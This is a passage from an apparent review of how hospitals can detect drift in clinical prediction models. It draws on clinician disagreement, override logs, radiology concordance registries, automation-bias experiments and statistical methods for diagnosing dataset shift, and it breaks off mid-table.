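One objection is that hospitals buy models because they detect what clinicians miss, so a clinician who reports every disagreement will report the model's successes along with its failures.

This is a good reason not to treat a single disagreement as an error, but it matters less for a change in the rate of disagreement. If clinicians disagree with a sound model in 10% of cases and the model is right in half of those, the baseline already includes its successes, so a rise to 15% still needs an explanation. The hospital can check what happened to the patients in dispute. If the model was wrong in all the additional cases, the share of disagreements in which it was right would fall from 50% to 33%. The hospital would need to review only the disputed cases, but it would have to wait for their outcomes and allow for the effects of any treatment.

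Rising disagreement is weaker evidence of a problem with the model if clinicians have become worse at spotting the condition, for example because a ward is short of staff. Disagreement would then rise because a sound model was catching more of the cases they missed, and switching it off would leave more of those cases undetected.

A pilot in Vietnam shows how a rejected alert can turn out to be right. Noori and colleagues logged alerts from a model that uses a wearable sensor's pulse signal to warn of worsening tetanus. For one patient who was becoming severely ill, they compared 33 alerts with a study clinician's assessments at the time. The clinician had confirmed eight. Another five, which the clinician had dismissed or marked as uncertain, came in the six hours before the patient reached the most severe grade of the disease. The remaining 20 were false alarms more than six hours from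 such a change. Most of the unconfirmed alerts were wrong, but a hospital that counted them all as errors would have included some early warnings. Because this example comes from one patient, it can't show how often this happens.

### Admission alarms and ageing lactate results in Bern

The clearest example of what bedside staff can and cannot notice comes from the intensive care unit at the University Hospital of Bern. Its model, BEACON, predicts circulatory or respiratory failure. The developers trained it on the unit's records of more than 55,000 patients admitted between 2008 and 2019. In 2024 the hospital replaced its data system, so the team had to reconnect the model's inputs. They then tested the model on records from the new system and ran it silently for a short time before clinicians received any alerts.

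The hospital then began a randomised trial in which two sub-units switch between periods with and without alerts. During three months of that trial, Noori and colleagues logged every prediction for 212 admissions in the group with alerts. BEACON recalculated its scores every five minutes, which produced 223,840 records. The alarm threshold was low enough to catch 80% of failures in the test data. After each alarm, the system stayed silent for a while, and for longer if the patient remained at high risk.

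Clinicians soon complained of frequent alarms just after admission. The logs showed that 16.5% of all alarms came in the first hour, which made up only about 1% of the monitored time because the average patient had about 88 hours of predictions. Alarm rates in that hour were nearly the same for patients who later developed organ failure and for those who remained stable (16.4% and 17.4% per patient-hour). The early alarms therefore did little to distinguish the two groups, and they came when doctors were already at the bedside. The team stopped sending doctors alerts during the first hour.

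The complaint led to a sensible change, but it was not necessarily a sign of drift. Little information is available about a patient who has just arrived, so the fault may have existed from the beginning, and three months of logs are not enough to determine whether it did.

Nobody at the bedside reported the opposite problem. BEACON's scores fell almost to zero as lactate results aged, even in patients who were about to deteriorate. To a doctor watching one patient, the falling score would have looked like recovery. The researchers found the pattern only when they grouped 8,718 predictions from 72 patients by the age of the lactate result.

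Clinicians' judgement was a poor check on the model here because it influenced the score. Doctors presumably ordered fewer lactate tests for patients who did not worry them, and the model, like others whose scores depend on clinicians' orders, then gave those patients lower scores. A doctor who was not worried would therefore have agreed with the low score, even if the patient was about to deteriorate.

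Alarms may have reinforced the pattern. The chance of a lactate test within four hours was 74% after an alarm, compared with 60% at randomly chosen times for the same patients. After adjustment for the time since the previous test, the rate of testing was 1.84 times as high after an alarm (95% confidence interval 1.29 to 2.62). If alarms prompted those tests, patients with high scores got fresh results while the results of patients with low scores grew older. But Noori and colleagues acknowledge that the doctors may have noticed on their own the deterioration that triggered the alarms.

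Some of the fall in scores may also have been reasonable. Patients who went almost a day without a lactate test were probably less ill at that point than those tested every two hours, even though all of them later deteriorated. The size of the fall is still worrying because the developers had expected such an effect but found only a minor one when they tested for it. Their test excluded moments with a missing lactate or blood pressure value, which removed many of the cases where the problem occurs.

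The logs also showed a lower AUROC for circulatory failure in women (0.81) than in men (0.87), a difference that no clinician could have seen patient by patient. A CUSUM chart of this difference briefly crossed its warning limit of 0.225 in early February 2026, reaching 0.231. Noori and colleagues attribute the crossing to small numbers of patients. The limit was also uncertain because they had estimated normal variation from just two 18-day periods.

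### Ignored alerts

Overrides, when staff dismiss an alert or do not act on it, are the easiest disagreements to count because the software already records them. But a clinician may ignore an alert without thinking it was wrong.

The Vietnamese pilot illustrates the difference between ignoring an alert and disagreeing with it. It logged 3,406 alerts from 15 patients, and clinicians annotated 1,105 of them. The more severe a patient's tetanus, the more likely clinicians were to judge that the alerts reflected real illness. Yet they were also more likely to ignore alerts for the most severely ill patients. Noori and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have had alert fatigue, been unsure what an alert meant, or already known that the patient was deteriorating. A hospital that measured disagreement by counting ignored alerts would have concluded that the model was getting worse for the sickest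 patients, even though clinicians found it more accurate for them.

Such counts also leave out many of the model's most confident alerts, because clinicians were available to respond only between 6 a.m. and 4 p.m. The model was more confident at night, when 39.8% of alerts had a probability of at least 90%, compared with 14.6% during the day.

Overrides are more informative when clinicians are asked for a reason. Clinicians in the pilot could attribute an alert to worsening tetanus, recovery or a hospital-acquired infection, or mark it as unexplained. Alerts stayed frequent while patients were recovering, and Noori and colleagues suspect this was because most of the training data came from the first five days in hospital. A growing number of "recovery" responses would point towards that gap in the data, which a count of overrides would not reveal.

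In this study, however, the alerts went to a clinician who was not treating the patient and who assessed the patient only after receiving the alert, so the assessments were not independent of the model. The staff who provided routine care did not know about the alerts, so the times at which they recognised severe illness were a better comparison.

### Report forms and agree buttons

Radiologists have more experience than most clinicians with reporting AI errors, but monitoring is still uncommon among them. For *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology*, Chow, Lee and Wu (2025) interviewed six radiologists in the United States and ten in Europe between April and June 2024. Ten of the 16 were not monitoring any AI, mostly because their projects were still in early testing. The researchers had chosen people with experience of AI or an interest in it, so monitoring may be even less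 common among ordinary radiologists.

Some departments let radiologists save a questionable case to a shared folder or scan a QR code that opens a short form. Local AI leads then review the cases during time set aside for this, explain the errors to colleagues and inform the vendor. The letter recommends a similar process. One radiologist said that regular feedback keeps people reporting and that otherwise "it just fades off". Another did not know what would count as an AI adverse event or how to report one to the vendor.

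In other systems, radiologists can click a button to agree or disagree with each result. One radiologist objected that "some will click, some won't click and you often click the errors". Another pointed out that a click for every scan adds to the workload that AI was supposed to reduce.

Selective reporting matters most when a hospital treats the number of reports as the rate of disagreement. Suppose clinicians disagree with 10% of outputs and report a fifth of those cases, so the hospital receives reports on 2% of outputs. If a staff meeting about AI safety raises the reported share to 30%, reports rise to 3% of outputs. Drift that raised disagreement from 10% to 15% would have the same effect. The hospital can distinguish the two causes only if it knows how many disagreements go unreported, for example from a random sample of cases.

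Reports are more useful as leads to investigate, especially for problems in small groups. At Mount Sinai in New York, the model of missed appointments predicted that patients would miss 31.7% of evening appointments, but they missed 58.5%. Evening appointments accounted for only 0.07% of predictions, so the error barely affected the overall figures. Noori and colleagues found the error by searching the logs, but a receptionist who worked only in the evenings might have noticed it within weeks.

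### Comparing AI findings with radiologists' reports

Radiologists already record their judgement when they write a report on a scan. A hospital can compare these reports with the AI results instead of relying on feedback from only those clinicians who choose to click a button. The usual measure is concordance, the share of scans on which the report and the AI result agree.

The American College of Radiology (2024) announced the launch of a national programme of this kind, the imaging AI registry Assess-AI, in November 2024. According to the *Assess-AI FAQs*, each hospital submits its AI results, details of the scan, patient demographics and the report with identifying information removed. A large language model, a program that processes and generates text, then answers a question about the report, such as whether the radiologist reported a bleed inside the skull. The registry compares this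 answer with the AI result and shows the hospital how often the two agree.

It also shows national figures and those for similar hospitals, which makes some problems easier to locate. If a new scanner reduces concordance at one hospital, that hospital will stand out. But a bad update from the vendor will reduce concordance everywhere, so a hospital can detect it only by comparing its current figures with its earlier ones.

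By 2026 the registry covered 12 uses of AI, including detecting brain bleeds, blood clots in the lungs and broken necks (American College of Radiology, 2026). Hospitals can examine locally the cases where the AI and the radiologist disagree. The announcement describes the technical design but not how often the two agree, so it provides no evidence yet that the registry has detected drift. According to an undated Radiology Business report, *ACR expands programs to help radiology practices integrate and trust AI*, four health systems were fully live in the registry and dozens more were preparing to join.

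*A Multi-agent Large Language Model Framework to Automatically Assess Performance* (Flanders, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared a commercial detector of brain bleeds with radiologists' reports on 29,766 head scans from 14 hospitals. The detector flagged 1,469 scans (4.9%). Nine language models classified each report's summary by whether it described a bleed. Two radiologists then read 1,726 of the reports, including every one on which the detector disagreed with the language models' consensus, so disagreements made up at most 5.8% of all scans.

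In 236 of the 1,726 reports (14%), the reviewers could not tell whether the patient had a bleed, for example because the summary mentioned only that nothing had changed since the last scan. On the remaining reports, the best language models had an AUROC of 0.78. These were mostly disputed cases, the ones a monitoring programme most needs to get right, so the figure understates how well the models read ordinary reports. *Real World Performance Evaluation* (2025), which covers 52,719 head scans over one year, found much better agreement between a language model and radiologists on a test set of 100 scans. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.92.

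The choice of language model also changed the detector's apparent performance. Flanders and colleagues measured performance with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 when two sets of yes-or-no answers are unrelated and 1 when they match exactly. The detector scored 0.52 when a single model, GPT-4o, read the reports and 0.57 when all nine models voted. If a hospital switched from GPT-4o alone to the nine-model vote halfway through the year, the detector's score would rise even though the detector had not changed.

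One radiologist in the study by Chow and colleagues argued that occasional misreadings would matter little in a large enough number of reports. That is true of random errors but not of systematic ones. The language models often mistook scalp bruises for bleeding inside the skull because the instructions had not clearly excluded scalp bruises. If a hospital began to admit more patients with head injuries, these mistakes would become more common and the detector would appear to miss more bleeds.

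The radiologists in the study by Flanders and colleagues could also see the AI result when they dictated their reports. To illustrate the effect on concordance, suppose that in a group of 100 patients with bleeds, radiologists confirm every bleed the detector finds but overlook half of those it misses.

| | Sound detector | Drifted detector |
|---|---|---|
| Bleeds the detector finds | 80 | 60 |
| Bleeds in the radiologists' reports | 90 | 80 |
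| True sensitivity | 80% | 60% |
| Sensitivity judged by the reports | 89% | 75% |

The detector looks better than it is in both periods, and its decline appears to be 14 percentage points instead of 20. The ten additional bleeds that both the detector and the clinicians now miss do not count as disagreements.

How often radiologists defer in this way is uncertain. Del Gaizo (2026), in *Trust Calibration, False-Alarm Burden, and Self-Reported Vigilance Behaviors Among Radiologists*, surveyed users of a similar detector in a national teleradiology network. Only a minority said they had become less vigilant, although people may not notice or admit it. The radiologists also complained that AI results sometimes arrived late. Late results could help with monitoring, because a radiologist who finishes a report before the result appears must have judged the scan independently. A hospital that logs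 when reports are finished and when results appear could compare how often radiologists agree with the model when they have seen its result first and when they haven't. The comparison would be imperfect if results tended to be late for particular kinds of scan or on busy nights.

When a finding is rare, overall concordance can also be high even if the detector fails completely. If 5% of scans show a bleed, a detector that never flagged anything would agree with about 95% of reports. Hospitals should therefore check concordance separately for scans the AI flagged and scans in which the radiologist reported a bleed.

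Other models can be used to check a model's output without a radiologist. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) describes a system that compares a bleed detector's output with those of five independent models. The comparison is available before anyone has written a report, and the detector's output cannot influence theirs. However, all six models use the same scan, so an image fault caused by a new scanner could cause the same error in all of them.

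## Experiments on whether clinicians notice a wrong model

Clinicians can warn a hospital about a faulty model only if they doubt its wrong outputs. Researchers have tested whether clinicians do so by deliberately showing them wrong predictions. The experiments generally find automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong.

### Deliberately wrong predictions

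Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. The participants read descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Axios' *AI guardrails can fall short in health care* (2023) reports that they diagnosed two cases alone and then six with a model's prediction, and that the researchers had deliberately biased the model in three of the six. One biased model gave a high probability of pneumonia to patients aged 80 or older. Half of the participants also saw a heatmap showing which areas of the chest X-ray the prediction was based on.

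| What clinicians saw | Diagnostic accuracy |
|---|---|
| No model | 73.0% |
| Standard model | 75.9% |
| Standard model with heatmap | 77.4% |
| Biased model | 61.7% |
| Biased model with heatmap | 64.0% |

On balance, the biased models led clinicians to get about one more decision in nine wrong. The models' errors resembled those caused by some kinds of drift, because they followed a rule and affected a particular group of patients. But the clinicians could not have worked out the rule from three cases, so they had to rely on the heatmap or their own reading of each case.

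*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports a much larger effect. In the experiment, 27 radiologists rated mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks, with suggestions from a supposed AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Readers | Correct after a right suggestion | Correct after a wrong suggestion | Disagreed with right suggestions | Disagreed with wrong suggestions |
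|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 20.3% | at least 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 18.7% | at least 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 17.7% | at least 45.5% |

The last two columns follow from the first two. A reader who gives a wrong rating after a correct suggestion, or the correct rating after a wrong one, has disagreed with the suggestion. The last column is a minimum because readers could also disagree with a wrong suggestion by choosing another wrong category.

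Disagreement can reveal a faulty model only if clinicians disagree more often with its wrong outputs than with its right ones. The very experienced readers did, and their rate of disagreement would rise from 18% to at least 26% if a model went from always being right to being wrong in 12 of 40 cases. Among inexperienced readers the rate might stay at 20%, in which case a hospital that counted their disagreements would not detect the change.

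Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, points out that the suggestions were wrong far more often than they are from systems in clinical use, and that no patient's care depended on the ratings. The mammography figures also compare wrong advice with right advice rather than with no advice, so the drop includes the help that right suggestions gave. Measured the same way, the drop in the respiratory experiment is 14 percentage points, from 75.9% to 61.7%, still far below the 37 to 60 points for mammograms. The respiratory cases probably gave clinicians more evidence of their own, and a biased model can still be right about some patients.

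A missing warning can also mislead clinicians. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten breast-screening readers in the UK's National Health Service interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. When the AI had missed a cancer, the readers' median sensitivity was 39% with the AI and 71% without it. The study was small and deliberately included many AI errors, but it suggests that clinicians may take a missing prompt as reassurance. A sepsis model whose scores drifted downwards would similarly miss cases.

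### Experience and training

Experience helped in the mammography experiment, but even the most experienced readers rated fewer than half of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was wrong. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with 20 radiology residents, also found that training protected against automation bias (odds ratio 0.09). That is a very large effect from a very small sample, and the residents read text descriptions of scans instead of images. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that non-specialists and junior trainees agree with wrong outputs more often.

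Teaching clinicians about AI does not seem to be enough to protect them from a model's errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan. According to Sánchez, its 44 physicians had all completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. One group could consult ordinary suggestions from a language model, while the other could consult suggestions that contained serious errors in three of six cases. Physicians in the second group reasoned less accurately, although they were free to ignore the suggestions. The course may still have reduced the harm, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison.

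Sánchez cites an experiment that gave physicians the same wrong advice, labelled as coming from either an AI system or a human expert. The advice harmed their accuracy to a similar extent under both labels, so the problem may have more to do with advice in general than with AI. A hospital could therefore weaken its own check by letting clinicians hear a senior colleague's or vendor's opinion before they have judged the case.

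### Explanations

An explanation could expose a faulty model by showing that a prediction rests on something irrelevant. In the respiratory experiment, according to the University of Michigan, heatmaps highlighted features such as low bone density in patients over 80, which is not a sign of pneumonia. Yet the biased models had lowered clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, and the heatmaps recovered only 2.3 of those points, a gain that was not statistically significant, according to Healthcare Dive. A heatmap shows which part of an image influenced a prediction, but the clinician still has to work out what the model detected there and whether it makes medical sense.

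Studies without planted errors give mixed results on whether explanations improve clinicians' accuracy. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* summarises an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with an AI prediction and 88.5% with both a prediction and an explanation, but the gain from adding the explanation was not significant. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2024) also found no significant gain in accuracy from adding explanations to predictions. A follow-up with 76 dermatologists, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025), found a significant gain, from 79.9% to 82.7%. Of the 76, 34 improved, 20 did worse and 22 stayed the same.

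Even a clear gain in accuracy would not prove that explanations help clinicians catch errors, because the gain could come from clinicians accepting more of the correct predictions. Sánchez warns that a persuasive explanation may raise trust without helping clinicians tell right outputs from wrong ones. On present evidence, a hospital should not rely on explanations to reveal drift.

### Judgement before the output

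Recording a clinician's judgement before they see the score keeps that judgement independent, but it is less clear whether this also protects the final decision. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, 185 medical students ranked possible diagnoses, used a chatbot and ranked them again. Their accuracy improved, though a second look at the case might have helped even without the chatbot. *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial* used a similar before-and-after design with 50 physicians. It randomized whether the patient in the video they watched was a white man or a Black woman, but all the physicians gave their judgement before they saw the advice.

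Participants in the 2024 melanoma study also began by making diagnoses unaided. With AI predictions, their average accuracy rose from 66.2% to 72.3%, but 31 of the 109 did worse. An average gain can hide people whom the advice misled. To test whether answering first protects them, researchers would have to randomly assign clinicians to give their first answer before or after seeing the output, then compare final decisions in cases where the output is wrong.

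Answering first may have a drawback, because clinicians can become attached to their first impressions. Sánchez describes a trial in which 50 physicians worked through complex cases using conventional resources, with or without the now outdated language model GPT-4. The median scores were 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. One explanation, which the trial did not test, is that physicians dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression.

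This drawback matters less for monitoring, because the hospital needs the clinician's first answer and can use it whatever the clinician decides afterwards. A doctor who writes "no sepsis", sees a high score and then orders antibiotics has still recorded a disagreement with the model. If the hospital had logged only the antibiotics, it would have counted the case as agreement.

### Critical care: reasoning about sepsis treatment

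Accuracy figures are little guide to how clinicians respond to a surprising output. In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, Sivaraman, Mason and colleagues (2026) asked 25 critical-care fellows (qualified doctors in specialist training) to think aloud while planning treatment for four complex sepsis patients. Each fellow had an AI display for three of the four patients. The displays drew on the 100 most similar past patients at one US medical centre. Different versions recommended a treatment, estimated the patient's risk or showed what earlier clinicians had done.

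For one patient, all the displays mentioned diuretics, drugs that remove excess fluid. Of the 19 fellows who saw a display, 12 considered diuretics and nine of those gave them. Only one of the six fellows without a display considered them. The difference is not quite significant with so few fellows (p = 0.07, Fisher's exact test). If it is real, merely listing an option can change a doctor's plan, so a plan made after seeing the display is not an independent check on the model.

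The fellows often rejected recommendations that conflicted with their own assessment. One dismissed the advice to withhold blood-pressure drugs after reasoning that the patient might have kidney failure caused by liver disease. Sometimes, though, a surprised fellow looked for a reason the AI might be right. One fellow, who saw a display that favoured stopping both fluids and blood-pressure drugs, suspected that the sedative propofol was causing the low blood pressure and decided to give some fluid but stop treatment if the patient improved. In other cases, fellows found new justifications for a surprising plan and adopted it.

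This is good clinical reasoning if the model is sound, but with a faulty model the same habit would lead clinicians to explain away the warning sign. A hospital could learn more from a note that a clinician found an output surprising than from the final decision, which may show no disagreement with the model.

Another type of cue listed a patient's unusual features. For a patient with a history of heart-valve disease, four of the five fellows who saw this cue looked for further evidence, decided that the disease had resolved, and concluded that the patient could tolerate more fluid. The AI would have suggested the opposite. Such a cue may support independent judgement better than a recommendation does, although five fellows are too few to establish this.

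The displays of earlier clinicians' choices are relevant to the other question in the letter by Finlayson and colleagues, whether one's own practice is atypical. Sivaraman and colleagues saw four cases in which fellows turned against their plan after learning that few others had chosen it. One who had meant to stop fluids and give diuretics remarked that "pretty much nobody did that". This fellow could learn from the display that the plan was unusual, but not whether it was worse. Such a display could also push doctors towards one hospital's past habits, even where practice has since improved.

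The study can't show how many errors the fellows would have noticed, because the cases had no agreed right answer and the researchers planted no wrong outputs.

### Colorectal cancer conferences: agreement or anchoring

Teams that agree with a model may have reached the same judgement independently, or they may have anchored on the model's answer, meaning they started from it and stayed close to it. Bräuner, Bruun and colleagues (2026), in *User perceptions of machine learning models as decision support for colorectal cancer*, studied four hospital teams in Denmark and Norway with a model that predicts death within a year of surgery. The model sorts patients into four risk groups (below 1%, 1% to 5%, 5% to 15% and above 15%).

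Overall, the teams placed 29% of patients in the highest-risk group and the model placed 33% there. The percentages for the other groups were even closer. Such totals can hide disagreement, because a patient the team rates too high can offset one it rates too low. The published results for individual patients are more informative. Every team discussed 24 patients, six under each of four conditions, and the conditions rotated across hospitals so that each patient was discussed under all four.

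| What the team saw | Decisions that matched the model's risk group |
|---|---|
| Referral notes | 21 of 24 |
| Referral notes and the model's risk group | 16 of 24 |
| Structured overview | 20 of 24 |
| Structured overview and the model's risk group | 20 of 24 |

Teams matched the model's answer in 36 of 48 decisions (75%) when they saw it and 41 of 48 (85%) when they didn't. Anchoring should have the opposite effect, making agreement more common when teams see the answer. Most of the agreement therefore seems to come from people and a model drawing similar conclusions from the same facts. The difference could easily be due to chance. A rough 95% interval for the effect of showing the answer runs from 26 percentage points less agreement to 5 points more, and the true uncertainty is greater because the same four teams made all the decisions.

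The comparison has two other weaknesses. The teams had only referral notes in the first simulation, saw the model's risk groups in the second, and had them hidden again in the third, by which time they could have learned how the model grouped patients. Each set of six patients also contained the same mix of risk groups, which an attentive team might have noticed. But agreement was already 21 out of 24 in the first simulation, before the teams had seen the model's groups.

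The team and the model can agree independently and still be wrong, since they mostly use the same records. The patients had undergone surgery at least a year earlier, so Bräuner and colleagues could in principle have compared both sets of estimates with actual deaths, but 24 patients would have been too few to show much about the accuracy of either.

A better test of anchoring would randomly assign half of the teams to see the model's real risk group for a patient and the other half to see the next higher group for the same patient. The range of answers would be the same in both halves if teams judged independently, but would shift toward the displayed group if they were anchored. If 15% of teams chose the higher group after seeing the real one and 35% chose it after seeing the altered one, researchers would need about 70 decisions in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.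 They could also ask each doctor to write down an estimate before seeing the model's group, to learn who changed their mind.

Clinicians may disagree with what a model seems to recommend even when its prediction is correct. In one discussion, a patient with a bleeding tumour was in the highest-risk group, partly because of severe anaemia and poor physical condition. Many team members began to doubt whether to operate, until a surgeon exclaimed, "But she is bleeding!" Most of the team then reconsidered, because removing the tumour would treat the cause of the anaemia. The prediction may well have been correct. The mistake would have been to decide against surgery because of the high risk after it, without asking what would happen if she kept bleeding. A hospital that logged this as a model error would look for a fault in the prediction rather than in how the team interpreted it.

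### Loss of skill after long use

A participant in the colorectal study worried that, with daily use, "the likelihood of questioning the model may decrease over time". Clinicians might also lose the skill they need to question it. The main evidence on this is a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues, reviewed by Sánchez, of 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres. The centres had introduced AI that points out polyps during colonoscopy. The researchers compared the adenoma detection rate in colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. This rate is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

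The doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 procedures in the first period and 22.4% of 648 in the second, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). At the earlier rate, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more patients during the second period. After adjustment for other recorded factors, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower in the second period.

Sánchez, who found no other direct evidence of lost skill, considers this an early signal, not proof. The detection rate might have changed for seasonal or other reasons, and the patients may have differed. For instance, if doctors came to use AI mainly for patients likely to have adenomas, the patients examined without it would have had fewer. Centres that did not introduce AI could have served as a comparison for the same months. The study also cannot show whether the decline lasted.

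The result may not apply to prediction models, because AI takes over part of the visual task of spotting polyps, whereas a sepsis score leaves the bedside examination to the doctor. But a similar loss of skill would be particularly harmful for monitoring. If clinicians became less accurate while the model deteriorated, they would miss more of its errors, and their rate of disagreement with it might not rise. Hospitals that collect a sample of judgements before staff see the score could also check for this by tracking how well those judgements match patients' outcomes from year to year.

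### From single wrong outputs to gradual drift

Experiments with planted errors show that clinicians often follow wrong advice, but these experiments are much weaker evidence on whether staff would notice gradual drift on a ward. In an experiment, the output is plainly wrong for a particular patient. With gradual drift, a model might predict a risk of 10% when the true risk has fallen to 8%, and no single prediction would be wrong enough to notice.

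Learning patients' outcomes would help clinicians notice a wrong model, but slowly. Suppose the share of correct alerts falls from 40% to 30%, and a doctor receives ten alerts a month. By the sample-size formula used earlier for outcomes, the doctor would need about 180 alerts, or 18 months, for an 80% chance of detecting the change, even with perfect records and no distractions. A ward that pools the alerts of 20 such doctors would collect that many in less than a month, but would still have to wait for the outcomes.

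The effects may also differ in size on a ward. Clinicians there can examine the patient, talk to colleagues and hear about a new laboratory test, so they might catch errors that they would miss on paper. But they are also busier and see far fewer errors among many more outputs, which could make them less alert. The Michigan nurses noticed a surge in sepsis alerts within weeks, but an experiment that fixes the number of outputs in advance cannot test whether clinicians would notice such a surge.

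A doctor may follow a wrong prediction while doubting it, or reject one without suspecting a wider fault in the model. The main results of the planted-error experiments measure how accurately clinicians answered, but the check that Finlayson and colleagues propose depends on whether clinicians report a concern.

A closer test would give clinicians several hundred past cases in their original order, with predictions that slowly worsen from an unannounced point. The clinicians would learn the outcomes after a realistic delay and could report at any time that they suspected the model. Researchers could then run a CUSUM chart on the same cases and see whether the clinicians or the chart detected the decline first.

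## Finding the cause and choosing a response

When a chart or a clinician's report suggests a problem, the hospital still has to find out what changed. In the order-set example, the model predicts 59 cases of sepsis per 1,000 patients and 23 occur, an observed-to-predicted ratio of 0.39. The same ratio could arise if infections had become rarer, and lowering every prediction would then be reasonable. Lowering them all would be a mistake if staff had stopped recording mild sepsis, or if the alerts had prompted treatment that prevented sepsis. It is also wrong in the order-set example, because the order set changed the meaning of only one predictor.

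### Investigating before recalibrating

*Against reflexive recalibration* uses "reflexive recalibration" to mean any mathematical adjustment of a miscalibrated model that ignores the cause of the miscalibration. In its main example, a model from hospital A predicts whether cancer will return after surgery. Hospital B finds the predictions wrong and recalibrates the model. The predictions are wrong there because pathologists at the two hospitals assess tumours differently.

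| Pathologists' practice | Better model |
|---|---|
| Most hospitals work like A | The original, in most hospitals |
| Most hospitals work like B | The recalibrated one, in most hospitals |
| Both approaches are common | Whichever matches the hospital's own approach |
| Three approaches are common | One of three models, depending on the approach |
| B is about to adopt A's approach | The original, even at B |

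According to the paper, automatic recalibration is likely to cause outright harm if A is typical or if B is about to switch. If A is typical, however, B's recalibrated version still suits B, and the harm falls on other hospitals that copy it. If B is about to switch, the recalibrated model is right until B does so.

The paper groups the causes of miscalibration under six headings, with published examples. The last column gives a check that each example suggests.

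| Cause | Example | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical practice | Pathologists now grade more prostate cancers as high-grade | Protocols, and the dates on which they changed |
| Human behaviour | People eat less salt and trans fat than the development patients did | Surveys of diet, smoking and exercise |
| Data collection | Clinics note a family history of cancer only if it is remarkable | How staff ask the question and record the answer |
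| Where hospitals use the model | A model built on trial patients underestimated deaths after heart attacks in the community | Age, other illnesses and route into care |
| Definitions | Two studies defined cardiovascular disease differently | Whether the error remains under a single definition |
| Links between predictors and outcome | Dementia models built on younger people failed in older ones | Whether the weights differ between age groups |

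The dementia models underestimated low risks and overestimated high ones, even after researchers refitted the intercept. Changing the intercept moves every prediction in the same direction, so it cannot correct both errors. They probably arose because the relationships of body mass index and cholesterol with dementia vary with age.

Knowing the cause can also save other hospitals work. About 5,000 US hospitals have an intensive care unit, many with fewer than five beds, and they cannot all run their own study of a sepsis model. A known cause can make a local study unnecessary. For example, a clinic that knows how it records family history can choose the right prostate-cancer model without one.

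The weakness of this approach is that a plausible cause may be wrong. Several explanations in the paper are untested, including the claim that sedation caused the delirium model's errors. According to the paper, an investigation needs expertise and good data, but even partial understanding helps. Patients keep receiving wrong predictions during the investigation, so a temporary correction with a fixed review date seems a reasonable compromise.

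### Identifying the type of shift automatically

Software can narrow the search. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, describe a method for images that needs no outcomes from the new patients. Suppose a hospital has 2,000 reference X-rays, 20% of them showing pneumonia, and 500 new ones. The method then works as follows:

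1. Compare the model's outputs for the two sets with Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests. Compare the images themselves with maximum mean discrepancy, after a second neural network has compressed them.
2. If either comparison finds a difference, estimate from the outputs how common pneumonia has become, say 40%.
3. Resample the reference X-rays so that 40% of them show pneumonia.
4. Compare the images again. If they no longer differ, prevalence shift explains the change.
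5. If they still differ, covariate shift is present, perhaps because of a new scanner. Compare the outputs again too. If they differed before the resampling and no longer do, prevalence has changed as well.

The method needs to compare both outputs and images. On chest X-rays, comparing outputs detected fewer than 5% of changes in the proportion of women. Comparing images detected 85% of these changes with 250 new images, provided the second network was trained on unlabelled images, but it missed more than half of the prevalence shifts.

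Roschewitz and colleagues tested the method on chest X-rays, mammograms and photographs of the retina. With 500 new images (or, for mammograms, 250 examinations of four images each), it correctly identified 85% of prevalence shifts and 89% of changes in scanner or image source. With 1,000 images, it identified 95% of prevalence shifts and 85% of mixed shifts. The false alarm rate stayed near the intended 5%, except for mammograms, where it was somewhat higher. The researchers created the shifts by resampling public datasets, so each had one or two known causes, while the causes of real changes may be less clear-cut.

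The distinction matters because the wrong correction can do harm. In the earlier two-group example, halving every patient's predicted odds after a covariate shift would give a prediction of 100 cases when about 160 occur.

The same reasoning cannot identify concept shift. In the order-set example, 80% of patients now have a lactate order. Before the change, only 30% of patients with sepsis had one, so prevalence could not explain the new figure even if every patient now had sepsis. The reasoning would therefore correctly rule out prevalence shift, but it would lead to the conclusion that covariate shift had occurred, which would wrongly suggest that the predicted risks are still right. Only outcomes or knowledge of the order set would reveal the error.

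### Dividing a drop between changed inputs and changed risk

Once outcomes are available, a hospital can estimate how much of a drop in performance comes from each source. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, start from a standard formula. Let Z(x) be the model's average error for patients with predictors x. Then

change in average error = [E_new(Z_old) − E_old(Z_old)] + E_new(Z_new − Z_old)

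where E_old and E_new are averages over the old and new mix of patients. The bracket is the part due to changed inputs. It shows what would have happened if the mix had changed and the risks had not. The last term is the part due to changed risk.

The answer depends on the measure of error, as the order-set example shows.

| Measure | Before | New mix, old risks | After | Due to inputs | Due to risk |
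|---|---|---|---|---|---|
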